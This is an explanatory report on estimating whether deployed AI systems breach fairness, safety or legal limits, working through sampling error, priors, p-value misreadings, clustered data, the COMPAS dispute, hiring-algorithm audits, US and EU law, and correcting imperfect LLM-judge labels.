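# Estimating whether a deployed AI model breaks fairness, safety or legal limits when the data are noisy and shaped by its users

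## What is being estimated and how it is done with clean data

Auditing a deployed AI model means finding out whether its behaviour in use stays within limits set by a law, a regulator or its own developer. An employer may have to make sure that a hiring tool does not select one group of applicants at a much lower rate than another. A chatbot's operator may have promised to keep harmful replies below one in ten thousand. Each requirement is a *constraint*, which is a limit on a measurable quantity. A *violation* exists when the true value of that quantity, over a stated population and period, is beyond the limit.

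Auditors must estimate the true value from records such as chat logs, tables of applicants and decisions, or files of complaints, because they have no access to the value itself. Inferring the model's behaviour from these records takes several steps, and each step adds its own error.

### From behaviour to record to estimate

The hiring tool's true behaviour is the set of decisions it makes on everyone who applies over, say, a year. Some never reach the auditor, because a branch office keeps its own files or the system deletes logs after ninety days. If the lost cases differ from the surviving ones, the record is skewed, and collecting more records of the same kind does not correct it. Chat logs have the same problem. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations from sites where people try out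 and compare chatbots, and warn that rates found there do not carry over to ordinary use.

A *judge* must then label the cases, for example by deciding whether a reply was harmful or a rejected applicant was qualified. A judge is any imperfect labeller, whether a classifier, a language model or a human reviewer. Judges produce both false positives and false negatives, and the errors can be large. In a study by Zeng and colleagues, 3.00 per cent of user turns were flagged as possible mistreatment of the chatbot, but the estimate fell to 0.90 per cent once they had measured how often the flags were right.

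Checking a fairness constraint also requires knowing each person's group. Many employers hold no data on race or disability, so auditors guess from names or addresses, and wrong guesses distort the comparison between groups.

The last step is to calculate a number from the labelled, grouped cases. Even if they are recorded perfectly, these cases are only a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different number because of *sampling error*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this idea precise for tests of language models by treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The test score is then an estimate of the score on that population.

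People interfere throughout this chain. A recruiter who trusts the tool interviews only the candidates it ranks highest, so nobody learns how the others would have done. Job-seekers find out which phrases score well and rewrite their CVs. When the developer retrains the tool on the results, this creates a *feedback loop*, in which a model's outputs change people or data, and these change the model's later behaviour or its measured record. The quantity the auditor is trying to measure then changes too.

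Sampling error is the only one of these errors that a larger sample of the same kind reliably reduces, and the only one that ordinary error bars cover. In the chat study, with its 1.5 million user turns, sampling error is below 0.03 percentage points by the usual formula, while the correction for wrong flags was 2.1 points.

### Auditing as the estimation of a risk

In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose treating auditing as the statistical problem of "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". After deployment, the data shift, users change their habits, and true labels arrive late or never, so a single pass or fail on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence of whether the model complies. The auditor should instead keep an up-to-date estimate of the probability that the model breaks the constraint, and call for intervention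 when that probability exceeds an agreed threshold. The paper compares this to partial-observation problems in control theory, where an engineer infers a machine's state from noisy sensor readings, but adds that people are harder to model than sensors.

The paper also defines a successful audit as one that puts a number on the risk, which the developer then uses to revise the model so that it passes. This definition is flawed because a developer who revises a model against an audit's measurements may improve the measurements and little else. The paper cites Volkswagen's diesel cars as an example of gaming a test, but only when discussing testing before deployment. It is a position paper that sets out an agenda and includes no worked estimate.

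Long before AI, metrologists had to decide whether things met a specification when nobody could observe the relevant property directly. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls conformity "a matter of probability" and defines the *conformance probability* as the probability that an item meets its requirement. One of its examples is waste water that may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. Suppose a laboratory measures 9, with a standard uncertainty of 1. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the conformance probability is 84 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent is the *risk of violation*, which is the probability of a violation given the evidence and the stated assumptions. It does not measure how much harm a violation would do.

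The guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows of. This is reasonable for a calibrated voltmeter, but most of the difficulty in an AI audit comes from systematic errors caused by missing cases, mistaken judges and users who react.

*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) treats an audit as narrowing the range of plausible values for a property, such as the accuracy gap between groups, until the range supports a defensible claim. It contrasts this with treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which suits a yes-or-no ruling under a legal standard. The risk of violation combines the two approaches by measuring how much of the full range of plausible values lies beyond the legal limit.

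The best recent survey of monitoring in practice is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with federal specialists, one with outside experts and a larger one with NIST's AI consortium. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. They list missing ground truth as a barrier, and one attendee called the recording of uncertainty "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Under human factors, the first gap they list is "insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops".

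That last finding comes from expert testimony rather than a count of studies, and the passage supporting it is broad, covering customer feedback for fine-tuning and comparisons between tests before and after release, as well as loops in the strict sense. Still, human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, as one would expect if practitioners keep encountering a problem that researchers have neglected.

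### A hiring tool with nothing wrong in the data

Suppose sampling error is the only error left. The auditor draws applicants at random from the year's total and knows each one's group and outcome, and no applicant's outcome affects another's. In the sample, the tool selected 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 46 of 200 in group B. The constraint requires B's selection rate to be at least 0.8 times A's, a figure from US employment guidelines.

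The rates are 0.30 and 0.23, and their ratio is 0.77. (Had the sample contained everyone who applied, and had the constraint covered only that year, there would be nothing to estimate. The ratio would be 0.77 and the violation a fact.) Sampling error in a ratio is lopsided, so statisticians work with its natural logarithm, here −0.266. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

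√[(1 − 0.30)/300 + (1 − 0.23)/46] = 0.138.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.585 to 1.005, so the tool may be far below the limit or may treat the groups equally.

If auditors repeated the procedure for computing a 95 per cent *confidence interval* on very many samples, 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value, provided that every assumption held. The 95 per cent is not the probability that any particular interval contains the true value (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read such results, intervals lead to fewer mistakes than significance tests do, but a high proportion of readers still overstate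 how sure they can be that the interval contains the true value.

To calculate the probability of a violation, the auditor also needs a *prior probability* for each possible value, which expresses how plausible that value was before the sample came in. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give a *posterior probability*, which expresses how plausible each value is afterwards. The risk of violation is the total posterior probability of all values beyond the limit.

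The simplest choice is a flat prior, under which all values of the log ratio are equally likely. The posterior is then a bell curve centred on −0.266 with a standard deviation of 0.138. The limit of 0.8 has a logarithm of −0.223, about 0.31 standard deviations above the centre. The risk of violation is the share of the curve below that point, which is only 62 per cent even though the observed ratio breaks the rule.

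More applicants would help, but slowly. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the risk would be 84 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 28 times as many. The 46 people selected in the smaller group account for 88 per cent of the variance, so adding applicants from group A would barely reduce the uncertainty.

The prior matters a good deal at this sample size, and even "flat" can mean more than one thing:

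| Prior | Risk before the sample | Risk after the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on the log ratio | not defined | 62% |
| Flat on each group's selection rate | 40% | 60% |
| Similar tools have ratios near 0.95 (mostly 0.78 to 1.16) | 4% | 11% |
| Similar tools have ratios near 0.70 (mostly 0.58 to 0.85) | 91% | 90% |

An auditor could defend the 11 per cent with good audits of comparable tools, but not with the vendor's brochure. With ten times the data, the last two rows would change to 58 and 92 per cent, which are much closer together. Without that much data, an honest report of the risk includes the prior used and, preferably, the risk under a second prior for comparison.

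### Why a p-value is not the risk of violation

Many audits report a p-value instead. Greenland and colleagues define it as the probability of getting a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if every assumption in the model, including the hypothesis under test, were correct. A p-value is therefore not the risk of violation, which is the probability of a hypothesis given the data. The first of the 25 misinterpretations they list is that a p-value is the probability that the hypothesis is true. The American Statistical Association also rejects this reading in its statement on p-values, as the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Statistics Organization Speaks Out on P Values*.

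In the hiring example, the usual test for equal selection rates between the two groups gives a p-value of 0.054, using the standard error above. A common variant that pools the two groups gives 0.046. On identical data, the difference is therefore significant at the conventional 0.05 level only under the second test, and neither test measures compliance with the limit of 0.8. An employer who reads 0.054 as "no significant difference, so we comply" overlooks a 62 per cent risk of breaching that limit.

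The opposite mistake is to treat a statistically significant difference as a breach of the limit. Suppose a tool selects 30,000 of 100,000 applicants in one group and 28,500 of 100,000 in the other. The p-value for a test of equality is below one in a billion, but the ratio of selection rates is 0.95, and there is almost no chance that the true ratio is below 0.8.

Testing against the limit itself is better. If the true ratio were exactly 0.8, a sample ratio as low as the observed one would occur 38 per cent of the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.38. This equals 1 minus the risk of 0.62 only because that risk was calculated with a flat prior on the log ratio. Under the prior centred on 0.95, the p-value is still 0.38 but the risk is 11 per cent.

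The same confusion affects *false alarms*, which are reports of a violation where none exists. A test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of the cases where the tool complies, but people tend to take this to mean that at most 5 per cent of alarms are false. Suppose that regulators test 2,000 tools, of which 100 break the rule, and that the test catches 80 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 1,900 that comply. The regulators get 80 true alarms and 95 false ones, so more than half of all alarms are false.

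### A harm that never shows up in the sample

Unlike selection rates, which measure common events, safety constraints often concern rare ones, so the sample may contain no violations. For example, an auditor might draw 3,000 chatbot conversations at random, label them without error and find no harmful reply.

The estimate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If it is p, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent cases is (1 − p) to the power 3,000. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p = 0.0998 per cent, just under one in a thousand. Any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful reply in more than 95 per cent of such samples. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the answer is always close to 3 divided by the number of cases. This is the *rule of three*. (It is a one-sided bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval is nearer 3.7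 divided by the number of cases.)

Drug regulators have relied on the rule of three for years. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. The rule also works for subgroups, though their smaller samples give higher upper bounds. If 150 of the 3,000 conversations were with teenagers, the upper bound for teenagers is 2 per cent. According to the same review, a side effect that nobody has seen can be given a higher official frequency than it really has, simply because few patients took part, so an upper bound should not be read as an estimate of the true frequency.

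When researchers report zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they searched, and how many people they followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the numbers and assumes that the judge would have recognised a harmful reply.

The sample is reassuring for a limit of one in a thousand, where a flat prior on the rate gives a 5 per cent risk of violation. It is close to useless for a limit of one in ten thousand. The flat prior then gives a risk of 74 per cent, but this mostly reflects the prior itself, which is spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent and so puts nearly all its weight above one in ten thousand. Jeffreys' prior, a standard alternative with more weight near zero, gives 44 per cent. A gap of 30 points between the results from two reasonable priors shows that the sample is too small to assess this limit. Lowering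 the 95 per cent bound to one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 clean cases.

### Many conversations, few users

All of this counts each conversation as a separate piece of evidence. That is correct if the auditor draws conversations at random from the whole log and wants to know the rate in that log, but not if the auditor recruits 300 users and takes ten conversations from each. In that case, a user's tenth conversation adds less information than another user's first, because someone who asks for cooking tips will probably ask for something just as harmless next time, and someone who tries to get around the safeguards will probably try again.

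Survey statisticians measure the loss with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1). Here n is the average number of cases per user, and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same user. It is 0 if the outcome of one conversation doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if all of a user's conversations turn out alike. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. With ten conversations per user and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 3,000 conversations are equivalent to about 810 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 0.37 per cent instead of 0.1. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 300, and the bound is 1 per cent. The adjustment is rough for rare events. The auditor also cannot estimate ρ from a sample with no harmful replies,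 because every case in it has the same outcome, and so has to take a value from earlier data or try several.

Uneven use reduces the number of independent cases further. Suppose that 1,000 people contribute one conversation each and 20 people contribute 100 each, again giving 3,000 conversations. The average is under three per user, but the formula for unequal groups uses the size of the group that the average conversation belongs to, which is 67. With ρ = 0.3, the sample is equivalent to about 144 independent cases.

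In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An auditor of emotional dependence who treated those conversations as independent would be far too confident in the result.

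Miller measured the effect of grouping on standard tests in which several questions share a passage of text or are translations of the same original. Error bars that allow for the grouping were 1.1 times as wide as those that ignore it on one test, 1.9 times on another and just over 3 times on a third. When the error bar is three times as wide, the sample gives only as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions.

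The correction needs a fair number of groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50; with 11 to 20, tests that should raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time do so 8 to 12 per cent of the time. *Position* (2025) argues against using the normal approximation on fewer than a few hundred cases. For small grouped samples, it uses a Bayesian model in which each group has its own rate, scattered around the overall rate.

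Copied messages are another source of repetition, besides repeat users. In the logs that Zeng and colleagues studied, 37.4 per cent of flagged user turns were exact copies of earlier flagged turns, and the 6,403 flags for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions covered only 2,199 distinct texts. They report an interval of 4.92 to 4.99 per cent for the share of turns that at least one detector flagged, a width that comes from treating all 1.5 million turns as independent. Because they counted every turn, the share needs no interval when it describes that archive, but it needs a much wider one when it is used as an estimate for other users in another year. An auditor who samples this year's log perfectly also needs a wider interval to draw conclusions about next year's users.

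## Stating the requirement as a quantity with a limit

The calculations so far assumed a numerical limit, such as a selection ratio of 0.8 or a harmful-reply rate of one in ten thousand. Most rules are not written that way. Before anyone can estimate whether a tool "discriminates" or a chatbot "endangers children", somebody has to decide which event to count, among which people, over what period, in what unit and against what limit. They also have to decide whether the rule covers the model alone or the model together with the people who use it. Changing any of these choices can turn a pass into a fail on the same records.

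### Replies, conversations and users

Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's replies are harmful. If harmful replies occur independently, a conversation of five replies has a probability of 0.99⁵ = 0.951 of containing none, so 4.9 per cent of such conversations contain at least one. For conversations of twenty replies, the figure is 18.2 per cent. An operator who has promised to stay below 2 per cent therefore keeps the promise only if the percentage refers to replies rather than to conversations of these lengths.

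Failures cluster, because a conversation that has gone wrong once tends to go wrong again. If 1 per cent of replies are harmful, the share of five-reply conversations with at least one harmful reply could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if harmful replies always fill whole conversations, to 5 per cent, if no conversation contains more than one. An auditor who needs a more precise figure has to label whole conversations.

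Counting users can change the measured rate even more. Suppose 990 people receive 10 replies each and 10 people receive 1,000 each, and 100 of the 19,900 replies are harmful. The rate per reply is 0.5 per cent. If the ten heavy users receive all the harmful replies, the chatbot has harmed 1 per cent of its users. If 100 different light users receive one each, it has harmed 10 per cent.

The population and period must be specified just as carefully. Teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software may use one model in very different ways, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out, so a single overall rate of toxic replies may describe neither group. They also raise the question of misuse. If a rule covers only reasonable use, somebody has to define "reasonable" and filter the logs accordingly, and the filtering introduces further errors. The choice of period can determine whether a model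 complies. Suppose a chatbot's harmful-reply rate is 0.05 per cent for eleven months and 0.5 per cent in the twelfth. If traffic is steady, the yearly average is just under 0.09 per cent, which meets a yearly limit of 0.1 per cent, but the rate in the twelfth month is five times what a monthly limit of 0.1 per cent would allow.

### The model alone or the model with its users

*Standalone performance* is how well a model's outputs match what would have happened had nobody acted on them. *Joint performance* is the result that the model and its users produce together. One can meet a limit when the other doesn't. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.75. Recruiters then interview half of the recommended candidates from A and two-thirds of those from B, so the interview rate is 30 per cent for both groups. The tool's recommendations miss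 the 0.8 limit, but the interview rates meet it. Recruiters can also turn balanced recommendations into unequal interview rates.

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues show how the way a model is used can make its harm worse. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some dialects, and those mistakes can affect a legal case if a court relies on the transcript. Vadlamani and colleagues favour measuring the risk of the human-AI team for this reason. This makes sense when a rule protects people from bad outcomes, but a purchaser comparing two products also needs to know how each model performs on its own. That can be hard to measure once a model is in use, because a doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the event that the model predicted.

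### One dataset, opposite verdicts

Fairness rules depend heavily on which event the auditor counts. The *selection ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. An auditor can calculate it without knowing who deserved to be selected, but needs that information for two other common measures. Both count the truly negative cases that the model flags. The *false positive rate* divides this count by the number of truly negative cases, and equals 1 minus the model's specificity. The *false discovery rate* divides it by the number of flagged cases.

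The difference became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased against Black defendants, and the developer, Northpointe, denied it. ProPublica published these counts for Broward County in Florida, treating a medium or high score as a flag and following defendants for two years:

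| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| **False discovery rate** | 37.0% | 40.9% |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 805, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Among the defendants it flagged, however, the share who did not reoffend was slightly lower for Black defendants than for white ones. Under a rule that allowed rates to differ by at most a quarter, COMPAS would fail if the rule applied to the first rate (false positives) and pass if it applied to the second (false discoveries). Vadlamani and colleagues show an audit, run with a program called AVOIR, that supported both sides of the dispute over whether COMPAS was fair,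 each under its own definition of fairness.

More data would not have settled the matter. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. True positives make up sensitivity × p of the group, and there are FDR/(1 − FDR) false positives for each of them, where FDR is the false discovery rate. Dividing by the share that did not reoffend gives

false positive rate = sensitivity × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × [p/(1 − p)].

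In these records the rate of reoffending, p, is 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. Even if sensitivity and the false discovery rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times as high. An imperfect tool cannot equalise all three quantities while the recorded rates of reoffending differ, so whoever writes the rule has to choose between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's. The first matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway, and the second to a judge who wants to know how far to trust a flag.

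### An overall pass that hides the individual jobs

The choice of population determined the result in the largest study of deployed hiring algorithms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them by having applicants play online games and feeding the results to a model for each job.

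Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest selection ratio is 0.90, above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had already reported a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then treated each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if its selection ratio was below 0.8 and a test of equal selection rates was significant at the 5 per cent level. For Black applicants, 136 of the 772 positions with enough data met both conditions. Testing hundreds of positions produces some significant results by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. After the correction, 10.6 per cent of positions still met both conditions, and these had received about a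 quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 5.3 per cent.

In an interview with Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana explained how the average conceals this. A model might over-select a group for warehouse jobs and under-select it for finance jobs. As an invented example, suppose that equal numbers from each group apply for both kinds of job. Employers select 50 per cent of group A for each kind, but 60 per cent of group B for warehouse jobs and 35 per cent for finance jobs. B's overall rate is then 47.5 per cent. The ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.95 overall but 0.70 in finance. Grouping the real positions by occupation did not help much either. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes, but one position in six showed adverse impact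 even after the correction.

About 60 per cent of applicants in the study did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people had done so. Their criterion also does not show that a position's true ratio is below 0.8, because the significance test compares the ratio with 1. The hiring tool in the earlier calculation would meet the uncorrected criterion even though its risk of violation was only 62 per cent. Despite these limitations, the correction makes it very unlikely that chance explains most of the disparities, and a pooled ratio still cannot show whether each job complies.

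Splitting the data by position leaves fewer applicants in each group, so intervals widen and more cases end without an answer. The solution is to choose the population that the rule is meant to protect and accept the wider interval, rather than pool jobs to narrow it.

### Measuring the wrong event accurately

An audit can use the right unit, population and arithmetic and still measure the wrong thing. In 2019 researchers examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health-care costs, which the systems used as a proxy for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recount the finding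 that removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

An auditor who checked predicted costs against actual costs could have found the algorithm accurate for both groups. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want every audit to name the stand-ins it uses, explain why they represent the real goal, and record who chose them. An auditor who followed their proposal would have known to look for separate data on patients' health, which were needed to reveal the gap in illness. The same concern applies to COMPAS, because courts care about crimes committed but the records contain only crimes that the police detected.

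### Why safety limits are harder to write

Employment regulators have had a numerical limit, the 80 per cent ratio, since the 1970s. Safety has no comparable figure, and Vadlamani and colleagues complain that much of the research assumes "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Part of the difficulty is that safety depends on context. A table of lethal drug doses is useful to a nurse but dangerous to someone in despair, and the chatbot may lack the information to tell them apart. Raman and colleagues conclude that fixed output limits, including the 80 per cent ratio, suit general-purpose models badly while nobody knows how people will use them. They would prefer to require developers to disclose who receives the model, and companies that build products on it to share information about use and run evaluations.

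Disclosure helps auditors, but it cannot tell anyone whether a particular product is safe enough. For a known product and a known group of users, a limit is possible. One might read:

*In each calendar quarter, at most one in 10,000 conversations with UK account holders under 18 may contain a reply that explains a method of self-harm, whatever the user wrote to obtain it. Two trained reviewers, working from a written guide, decide whether a reply does so.*

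Under this wording, attempts to trick the chatbot count, a conversation with three such replies counts once, and a reply that merely fails to mention a helpline does not count. A service with five million such conversations a quarter could have 500 harmful ones and still comply. If a typical teenager has 20 conversations a quarter and failures are independent, up to one teenager in 500 would receive a harmful reply. A regulator who finds that unacceptable needs a lower limit. This limit requires a sample of about 30,000 conversations without a harmful reply, and a lower one would require a correspondingly larger sample.

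Any limit on a rate can also be met without reducing harm. If the operator adds a homework helper that doubles the total number of conversations without adding harmful ones, the rate halves but just as many teenagers come to harm. Counting only conversations in which the user brings up self-harm would prevent this, but it would require a further judgement about which conversations those are. Another solution is to limit the number of harmful conversations as well as the rate.

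### What the law requires

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies applying the guidelines generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The guidelines set no minimum sample size or error rate. Agencies first assess the total selection process for a job, which is a joint measure, but the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not justify a discriminatory step in the process.

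A ratio below 0.8 prompts an inquiry but is not in itself illegal, because the employer may be able to justify the procedure. A tool can therefore violate the constraint, as this report uses the term, without its user breaking the law.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from June, calls them unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race, but notes that they are "still in effect today". The federal government's personnel agency removed references to them from its hiring rules on 31 July, which has limited effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law,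 has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, so anyone citing the guidelines should check whether it has been issued. Rescission would take away the number that employers are used to. They would still be liable for disparate impact, because that liability does not depend on the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses.

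New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The city's rules require selection ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The rules don't define a failing ratio. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and may use test data if there are too few real cases for a statistically significant audit, but the rules don't set a sample size or significance level. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's worked example appears to merge data from several employers, which could make the published figures reassuring even for a tool with the disparities they found. Employers also have considerable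 freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them.

The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring tools as "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and makes providers declare the accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for future operations. This clause does not clearly apply to a model that stays fixed while recruiters grow used to following it or applicants learn to write for it.

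Article 72 fills some of that gap by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Providers decide in the plan how many cases to examine and how sure to be.

An amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to another National Law Review article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18283, a standard on managing bias. Complying with it would give providers a legal presumption of conformity only after the European Commission publishes a reference to the finished version.

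| Provision | Limit | Sample size | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | None, but small numbers carry less weight | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | None; the ratio must be public | None; groups under 2% are optional | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | None; the provider declares its accuracy | None | None |

An auditor working under any of these laws therefore has to supply most of the statistical specification. The auditor should publish it, because another auditor could reasonably have chosen a different one.

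### Who has to prove what

Even after the quantity and limit are fixed, many audits will produce an interval that contains the limit. The outcome then depends on which side has the burden of proof. Under Title VII, the US statute on employment discrimination, the complainant must first demonstrate that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

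The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would shift the balance towards employers by presuming that selection procedures are job-related. Former agency leaders object, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, that the Supreme Court has long treated the statute as enforceable as written, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence that no other justice joined. Buying a tool that has passed an audit does not move the burden to the vendor. Bana told Dunham that the hiring firm bears the legal risk, although the judge in a case against the software company Workday has ruled that a vendor can also count as an employer.

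In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall argue that the law requires complainants to show that a disparity is not an accident of sampling or measurement, but lets a company declare its model fair after one favourable test. They trained four kinds of model on mortgage data from Boston, split at random into training and test sets in ten different ways. Averaged over the ten splits, logistic regression was by far the least fair, with a 20 percentage point gap in selection rates between men and women, against 9 to 11 points for the others. On one split, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A company that reported only that split could present its least fair model as its fairest. Black and colleagues want companies to register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run.

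Their argument supports requiring evidence as strong for a claim of compliance as for an accusation of violation. An audit therefore needs three verdicts instead of a plain pass or fail. With example thresholds of 5 and 95 per cent, a model is *shown to comply* if the risk of violation is below 5 per cent, *shown to violate* if it is above 95 per cent, and *undetermined* in between. The hiring tool with a 62 per cent risk is undetermined.

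Undetermined verdicts will be common. Suppose a tool selects 30 per cent of group A and 21 per cent of group B, so its true selection ratio is 0.7, well below the limit. With 1,000 applicants from A and 200 from B, and a flat prior on the log ratio, only about 23 per cent of audits would show a violation, and about 76 per cent would be undetermined. With ten times as many applicants, about 90 per cent would show the violation.

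When a result is undetermined, it is better for regulators to require more evidence than to treat it as a pass or a fail. Treating it as a pass would let an employer protect a discriminatory tool by keeping few records, and treating it as a fail would fail small employers for being small. The Uniform Guidelines already contain a version of the requirement for more evidence. When figures suggest adverse impact but the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider the same procedure's results over a longer period or in similar circumstances elsewhere. The results from elsewhere would serve as a prior.

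## Correcting for mistakes in labelling outputs

The calculations so far assumed that every label was correct. But nobody can carefully read millions of conversations, so operators leave most of the labelling to a judge, often another language model, and the judge makes mistakes. An auditor who knows how often it makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true rate from the number of flags. The corrected rate may be far from the raw one and is usually much less certain.

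### From flags to a rate

Let p be the true share of harmful conversations and q the share that the judge flags. Harmful conversations make up p of the total, and the judge flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Harmless ones make up 1 − p, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 minus its specificity. Adding the two gives

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

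Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction* (1978), which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless conversations equally often.

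Suppose a chatbot's operator has promised that at most 0.5 per cent of conversations will be harmful. A judge flags 120 of 10,000 conversations drawn at random, or 1.2 per cent. Careful reviewers have also put together 100 conversations they know to be harmful, of which the judge flags 80, and 2,000 they know to be harmless, of which it flags 20. Its sensitivity is therefore 80 per cent and its specificity 99 per cent, and the corrected rate is

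(0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.79 = 0.25 per cent.

The raw rate is more than twice the limit, but the corrected rate is half the limit. At a true rate of 0.25 per cent, 10,000 conversations contain about 25 harmful ones. The judge correctly flags 20 of them and wrongly flags about 100 harmless conversations, so five in six flags are wrong.

All three inputs are estimates, and each adds its own sampling error. With n conversations in the main sample, m₀ labelled harmless cases and m₁ labelled harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

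[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

The three terms in the square brackets are 1.19, 4.93 and 0.01 millionths. Dividing their sum by 0.79² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Lee and colleagues recommend a 95 per cent interval that excludes impossible values and is calculated after adding a few imaginary cases to each count, to make it more reliable in small samples. Here the interval runs from 0 to 0.85 per cent, and the limit is well inside it.

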